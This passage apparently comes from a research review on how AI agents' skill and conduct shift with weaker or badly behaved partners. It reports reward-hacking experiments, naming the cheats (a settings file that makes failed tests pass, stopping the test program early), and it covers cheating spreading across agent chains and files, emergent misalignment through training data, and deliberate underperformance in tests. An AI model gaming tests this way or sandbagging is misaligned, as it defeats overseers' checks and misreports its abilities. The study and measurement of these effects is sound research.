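Suppose β is 2 and *h*, the leaning towards A, is 0.2. An agent that sees an even split then chooses A 69% of the time, yet a group pushed towards B can stay there with about 94% of its members supporting B. If the leaning is strong enough for an agent to choose A more than about 74% of the time at an even split, the group returns to A. By this measure, more than 60% of the opinion pairs tested with Gemma 3 could leave a group stuck on the opinion its agents lean against.

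The change persists after the stubborn agents are gone, but only within the group, and an agent questioned alone still gives its usual answer. Most of the opinions were contested political views or matters of taste, so a switch is not necessarily a move to a worse norm. Misconduct could spread in a similar way. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) describes how agents that see others benefit from breaking a rule may expect more agents to break it, so rule-breaking dies out below a critical mass and takes over above it.

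### Cheating among coding agents

In experiments on cheating, some norms are clearly better than others. The agent can pass an automated test either by solving a programming problem or by tricking the test, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave 1,260 agents problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. A scripted teammate said that it had cheated, said that it had left the test failing and reported it, or said nothing. The table shows how many agents cheated.

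| Model | Cheating teammate | Silent teammate | Honest teammate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.3% | 78.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 90.0% | 78.3% | 73.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 76.7% | 83.3% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek changed most, and the honest teammate affected it more than the cheating one. After reading the cheating teammate's message that everyone cheats on such tests, 35.6% of the DeepSeek agents that cheated described cheating as normal, compared with 2.1% when the teammate was silent. GPT-5.6 Sol never read the message, and in most cases it had already cheated by the time the teammate posted it. Each agent did only one task, so the experiment can't show whether the teammate's influence lasted.

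Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, come closest to pairing a strong, well-behaved agent with a weaker, worse-behaved one. They trained two small models until they often cheated, then showed other models, most of them stronger, examples of the small models' code from different problems. One small model usually cheated by adding a settings file that made failed tests count as passed, and the other by stopping the test program before it could record a failure.

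| Model shown ten examples | Cheated after seeing the settings-file trick | Cheated after seeing the early-stop trick |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Some strong models copied the cheat far more than a weak one did, perhaps because copying it takes skill. The settings file may also have looked like an ordinary part of the test setup. GPT-5.5 usually cheated at a low rate, but after seeing the settings-file trick, it cheated in up to about a quarter of the cases where its first attempt failed and it could try again.

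The researchers then removed the small model and passed code along a chain of agents, each learning from the previous one's passing solutions. When cheats are rare, their share is multiplied at each step by

R = *k*θ / *u*

where *k* is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats when one of them is a cheat, and *u* is its success rate when none is. With five examples and θ = 0.1, R is 1.25 if the agent solves 40% of the problems, so cheating grows. If it solves 80%, R is 0.63 and cheating dies out, because honest solutions crowd out the cheats. Skill can therefore protect a group even though it also makes cheats easier to copy.

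On hard problems, cheating continued in several chains after the small model was gone. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early-stop trick became more common as more persuasive excuses for it accumulated in the code. But the agents' weights stayed fixed, and each agent was still reading code that could contain the cheat. Hu and colleagues did not test whether an agent would keep cheating without such examples.

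### What carries over to the next task

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents a second problem on which they saw no cheating. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had seen no teammates' work. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, cheating spread through networks of 256 agents on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next. Most of the influence therefore seems to have depended on what remained in the conversation.

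*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes agents that wrote ideas they had picked up from others into files, where the ideas remained after the agents' working memory was cleared. Agents that were explicitly warned about self-spreading ideas resisted them.

Training data can have a more lasting effect than files, which can be deleted, because it changes a model's weights. Chang and colleagues summarise earlier work on *subliminal learning*, in which a model trained on another model's output picks up the other model's traits, even if the output never mentions them. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers trained an unaltered GPT-4.1 on a misaligned version's answers about itself. The unaltered model became misaligned too, mostly in its actions, while answers from a normal version had no similar effect. The misaligned version took no part in the tests,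 so the change outlasted contact with it. However, the two were versions of the same model and never worked together.

### The missing experiment

No published study pairs a capable, well-behaved agent with weaker, worse-behaved partners, updates the strong agent's weights while they work together, and later retests it without those partners. Hu and colleagues used such a pairing but left the strong models' weights unchanged. Piche and colleagues updated the weights, but their greedy agents had trained with copies of themselves.

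The experiment would need four groups of partners: weak and honest, weak and dishonest, strong and honest, and strong and dishonest. If a researcher used only weak, dishonest partners and the strong agent began to behave worse, the cause could be their weakness, their dishonesty or the training itself. Claude Opus 5.5 would be a demanding first subject, because it never cheated in the experiments by Ozer and colleagues or by Vaid. Both studies kept its weights fixed, so nobody knows whether it would still behave well after months of training in which cheating partners earned more.

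## Measuring accommodation and lasting loss

Researchers have measured how much an agent forgets when its partners change, but rarely when a strong agent is paired with a weak partner. With a few extra comparisons, their methods could separate accommodation from lasting loss.

### Lifelong Hanabi

In *Lifelong Hanabi*, a strong agent meets one new partner after another, and researchers keep retesting it with the earlier ones. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, took a learner and its partners from a pool of more than 100 self-play agents. The partners' weights stayed frozen while the learner's changed. For each earlier partner,

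forgetting = best earlier score with that partner − score now

The researchers scored each pair first without further training, and again after the learner had updated its weights 50 times while playing with that partner. The second score is a small test of recovery. The table shows their results for five partners, converted to ordinary Hanabi points and averaged over five training runs.

| Training method | Average score | Forgetting | Average score after 50 updates | Forgetting after 50 updates |
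|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partner after another | 9.8 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| The same, with stored games | 11.0 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 5.0 |
| The same, with protected weights | 13.8 | 7.0 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| All five partners at once | 17.5 | 0 | 19.3 | 0 |

The second method mixes games with earlier partners into training. The third, elastic weight consolidation, slows changes to the weights that mattered most for playing with earlier partners. Both reduced forgetting by more than half, but neither matched training with all partners at once.

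Low forgetting can also mean that an agent learned little. With a different rule for updating the weights, the learner that used stored games forgot only 1.3 points but averaged just 12.5. Even training with all five partners at once reached only 12.5 under that rule.

The researchers also tested the learner with a copy of itself and with 20 unfamiliar agents. After training with stored games, its score with the copy fell from 23.9 to 20.9, while its average with the unfamiliar agents rose from 8.2 to 16.3. Training with all five partners at once lowered the score with the copy by the same amount, so meeting the partners in sequence was not the main cause of the drop.

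Each of these partners came from a pool of agents that play well with copies of themselves, so none was weak. An agent can therefore lose an eighth of its self-play score by training with partners about as good as itself. A researcher who saw the same drop after training with a weak partner could easily blame the partner's weakness.

The fall is not necessarily capability regression either. The learner may have moved to conventions that suit more partners, and Nekoei and colleagues did not check whether it could regain its old self-play score.

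### Later studies of changing partners

Fifty updates are far too few to show that a skill has gone. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, found that Hanabi agents needed millions of games to adapt to partners trained by other methods. They measured the speed of adjustment by *adaptation regret*, the total number of points an agent misses while it adapts:

regret = T × best possible score − total score over T games

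An agent that starts well or improves quickly has low regret, but this measure can hide differences in how agents learn. For example, an ordinary self-play agent improved faster at first, while an Off-Belief Learning agent ended with a higher score, so which one looked better depended on when the researchers stopped measuring.

The speed of adjustment also changed with the learning rate, the number of games in each update and the number of stored games, so comparisons of recovery times should use the same settings for every agent.

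In *MEAL*, Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to Overcooked. One agent trained with eight frozen partners in turn, for 100 million steps each. Such partners came from several sources and included cooks that act at random, stand still or handle only onions. Without protection against forgetting, the agent's performance with earlier partners fell sharply whenever a new one arrived. Methods that protect important weights preserved much more of that performance. The main results average over all eight partners, so they do not show whether a weak partner caused more forgetting than a strong one.

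The length of training can also change the conclusion. In another experiment, the agents learned one kitchen after another. Two versions of elastic weight consolidation performed about equally well over ten kitchens, with scores of 1.60 and 1.55, where 1 is the best a lone cook could do. Over 100 kitchens, the first version scored 0.23 and the second 1.45.

### Why self-play systems keep old opponents

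Agents can forget even when they train only against themselves. Inverse quotes DeepMind's example of rock-paper-scissors, in which an agent that prefers rock learns to play paper, then scissors, and then rock again. Each new version beats the one before it, but the agent doesn't get better at the game.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, therefore also trained against frozen copies of its earlier versions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setting. The last column gives the agent's win rate against whichever past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

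| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half weighted past versions | 1540 | 71% |

The first and last agents have almost the same rating, but the first tended to lose to at least one of its own earlier versions, which a single rating would not show. Training equally against all past versions reduced forgetting but led to a much lower rating, perhaps because the agent spent many games on opponents it could already beat.

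To avoid wasting games in this way, Vinyals and colleagues chose past opponents with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

where *x* is the agent's chance of beating that opponent and *p* controls how strongly the choice favours difficult ones. When an agent was struggling, they used x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents near its own level. The table shows how each formula would divide games among three opponents if *p* were 2.

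| Chance of beating the opponent | Share of games, (1 − x)² | Share of games, x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% |

In the full system, AlphaStar's main agents played 35% of their games in self-play and 50% against a weighted selection of past opponents. They played the remaining 15% against past versions they could no longer beat and against *exploiters*, agents trained to find their weaknesses. DeepMind (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws. An exploiter may know only one trick and be easy for others to beat, but adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1540 to 1824. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes a later version whose exploiters train towards specific goals and are better at finding weaknesses.

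OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, trained on a simpler mix of 80% games against its current version and 20% against past ones. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), each past version had a score that fell when the current agent beat it, so the agent faced easy opponents less often.

The same paper gives an example of why fixed test opponents matter. When the researchers repeated the training, the agents began buying a powerful item that enemies can pick up when its owner dies. The agents' skill against a fixed set of reference opponents then declined, but it kept improving when the researchers banned the item. A self-play win rate could not have revealed the decline, because it always stays near one half.

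AlphaStar's weighting gives an agent more practice against the opponents it does worst against, who are usually strong. In a cooperative game, the same formula would give it more practice with weak teammates and less with strong ones, because an agent usually gets its worst results with weak teammates. Reserving a fixed share of games for strong teammates would be safer.

### A test for playing down

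To measure the effect of a weak partner, a researcher can take two copies of an agent that is already strong:

1. Score the agent with the weak partner, with a strong partner, and alone if the task allows it.
2. Train one copy with the weak partner. As a control, train the other copy for just as long with a partner equal to itself.
3. Freeze both copies' weights and repeat the scores.
4. Retrain both copies with the strong partner and count the steps each needs to recover.

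Neither copy should be paired with the strong partner before step 4, except in tests. If the weak partner learns during step 2, the later test should use the version saved before training. Otherwise the pair's score may rise only because the weak partner has improved.

*Accommodation gain* measures how much better the agent has become at playing with the weak partner:

accommodation gain = score with the weak partner after training − score before

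*Retained strength* is the share of its former score that the agent still earns with a strong partner:

retained strength = score with the strong partner after training / score before

These measures compare an agent with its earlier self, unlike the relative synergy gap, which compares a team with its best member.

*Convention choice* is the share of games in which the agent uses the harder convention when its partner can follow either one. It is needed because an agent may score poorly with a strong partner without having lost any skill. In the earlier payoff example, a game with a strong partner was worth 9.5 points with the hard convention and 6 with the simple one. An agent that used the hard convention in only one game in five would average

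0.2 × 9.5 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.7

points, about 70% of what it could earn, even if it still played the hard convention perfectly.

The partner in this test should follow the agent's lead, because a partner that chooses the convention would hide the agent's preference. Pairing the agent with a second partner that plays only the hard convention can then show whether the agent can still play it. Researchers should identify the convention from the agent's actions rather than from its reward, since different plans can earn about the same reward, as in Overcooked.

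An agent's solo score helps show which skill it has lost. If it does as well alone as before but worse with a strong partner, it may have kept its basic skill and lost some of its ability to coordinate. In Overcooked, Tomilin and colleagues calculate the best possible result for a lone cook in each kitchen, which gives a natural scale for solo scores. They also point out that two agents can deliver the same number of soups whether they share the work or one does it all, so researchers should record each agent's contribution as well as the total.

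### Counting the steps to recovery

Step 4 shows how lasting a fall is. If the agent plays at full strength with a strong partner without retraining, it probably has a conditional policy. If it needs a little retraining, the skill was dormant, and if it needs a lot, most of the skill was lost.

A conditional policy may need a few games to recognise a new partner, so the researcher should allow the agent these games before counting training steps. The agent could also have found one way of playing that suits both partners. To rule this out, the researcher can put the agent in the same position after a few moves with each partner and see whether it acts differently.

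How much retraining counts as "a lot" depends on the task, so the researcher also needs to train a new agent from scratch with the same strong partner as a baseline. Suppose the new agent takes a million games to reach the target score. An agent that gets back to that score in 20,000 games must have kept most of what it needed, while one that takes 800,000 has kept little.

Other research on forgetting supports this use of relearning speed. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) cites an experiment comparing a model that had lost a skill with one that had never had it. The two behaved alike, but the first relearned the skill faster than the second learned it.

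Fast recovery can come with other losses, though. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes a model that regained deleted knowledge within four or five passes through the training data but scored 0% on the knowledge it was supposed to keep. During step 4, the researcher should therefore also keep testing the agent with the weak partner. If the accommodation gain disappears as the old strength returns, the agent is replacing one way of playing with another instead of learning to use both.

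The length of training with the weak partner also matters. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) taught small models an artificial grammar, then trained them further on text that used only half its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules but could still interpret them. They lost that ability only after training orders of magnitude longer.

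The models stopped using the rules after a time inversely proportional to the learning rate, but lost the ability to interpret them after a time inversely proportional to its square. At a tenth of the learning rate, the first change would take ten times as long and the second a hundred times as long. The researchers found a similar delay in a model trained on two languages and then on one. The experiment with rules involved no partner, but if training with a weak partner has a similar effect, a short experiment could find that a skill is only dormant when a longer one would find that it is lost. Saving copies of the agent throughout step 2 and running the recovery test on each would show when the loss begins.

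### An invented example

Suppose an agent scores 40 with a weak partner and 100 with a strong one. Two training methods produce versions A and B of the agent, and the control trains for as long with a partner of equal skill. All numbers here are invented.

| | With the weak partner | With the strong partner | Accommodation gain | Retained strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 100 | | |
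| Version A | 62 | 97 | 22 | 97% |
| Version B | 62 | 70 | 22 | 70% |
| Control | 45 | 99 | 5 | 99% |

A and B score equally well with the weak partner, so testing them only with that partner would not reveal a difference. The control gained 5 points without training with the weak partner, so the other 17 points of each version's gain can be attributed to that training. A scores 2 points below the control with the strong partner, while B scores 29 points below it.

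An average over partners could hide B's loss. If 60% of the partners were weak, A would average 76 points and B would average 65.2, slightly more than the 64 the agent would have averaged before training.

Suppose the researcher counts 95 points with the strong partner as recovery. A needs no retraining. Its change is accommodation, and the missing 2 points may be the cost of working out who its partner is. What happened to B depends on how long it takes to reach 95:

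- If B gets there in 20,000 games, when a new agent needs a million, its old skill was mostly dormant. Convention choice would show whether it had simply been using the simple convention.
- If B needs 800,000 games, it has lost most of the skill. This is capability regression, as in the attuned chess agent that Hamade and colleagues trained, if that agent's strength proves equally hard to restore.

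The control matters in this step too. If the strong partner had used an unfamiliar convention, the control might also have started below 95 and needed 15,000 games to adjust. In that case, most of B's 20,000 games would have been ordinary adjustment to a new partner.

### Testing for worse norms

A test for norm regression should measure conduct rather than score, because an agent's score may rise when it starts to cheat. One measure is how often the agent cheats when it has the chance. The researcher would record this rate before and after the agent trains with a badly behaved partner, then retest the agent with an honest one. A control agent should train for the same length of time with an honest partner as skilled as the badly behaved one.

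Detecting rare misconduct takes many tests. An agent that cheats 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 independent tests without cheating.

For step 4, the researcher would retrain the agent with honest partners and count the steps until its cheating rate returns to the control's. Quick recovery is less reassuring here than with a skill, because the agent would still cheat until it was retrained. Luo and colleagues warn that stopping an unwanted behaviour does not by itself remove the knowledge behind it, so the agent may also return to cheating later. To test this, the researcher could pair both the retrained agent and the control with the badly behaved partner. If the retrained agent starts cheating much sooner than the control, its earlier training with that partner has had a lasting effect.

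### Testing language models

If a language model's weights never changed, as in the maze task, starting a new conversation without its old notes removes any downshift, so step 4 is unnecessary.

The solo test for a model that has trained with a weak partner should include difficult problems, because the Instruct model's loss after naive sharing appeared only on those.

Tests of convention choice are also easy to adapt. In the maze task, a scripted partner could accept either a full description of the map or a loose one, and the researcher would count how often the model gives the full description without being asked.

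Before any retraining, the researcher should also check whether a prompt restores the old play. The prompt could tell the model that its partner is an expert and ask it to use its best method. It must not teach the model anything new, unlike the written description of the Will-Hanabi bot's conventions given to Claude Fable 5.1. Giving the same prompt to the original model and the control would show how much of an improvement comes from new information.

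### What else can mislead the test

An unfamiliar partner can lower an agent's score even if the agent has lost no ability. *OvercookedV2* (2025) attributes most failures with new partners in the original Overcooked to situations the agents had not met in training. An agent that has trained for months with a slow cook may rarely have seen both pots full. Its first games with a fast partner would then go badly, but a few games of practice might fix this.

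The weak and strong partners should also differ in skill but not in style. One way to do this is to start with one program and remove some of its abilities. In the Overcooked tests of *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, the same planner controlled every partner, but one type could not pick up vegetables and another could not chop or deliver. It would also help to use agents whose conventions vary little between training runs, like the text-based Hanabi agents that Sudhakar and colleagues trained.

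Too few training runs can make a small effect impossible to detect. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With three runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference between version A and the control would be about 4 points, twice the difference. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 50 runs of each. Three runs of each would be enough to show version B's 29-point gap clearly.

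Playing more games with the same trained agent would not solve this problem, because the uncertainty comes from differences between training runs. Even with five runs, one of Tomilin and colleagues' estimates of forgetting was 0.72 with a margin of error of 0.24.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. A language model might play badly in a test to avoid the consequences it expects from a high score. If it then did its best once training rewarded success, it would recover quickly, as would a model with a dormant skill. Varying the stated purpose of the test could help to separate these cases, since a model that is underperforming deliberately may do better when it has no apparent reason to hold back. Comparing the model with the control would help only if neither had a reason to hold back. If both copies underperformed by the same amount, their scores would show no loss and would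 not measure what the model can do.
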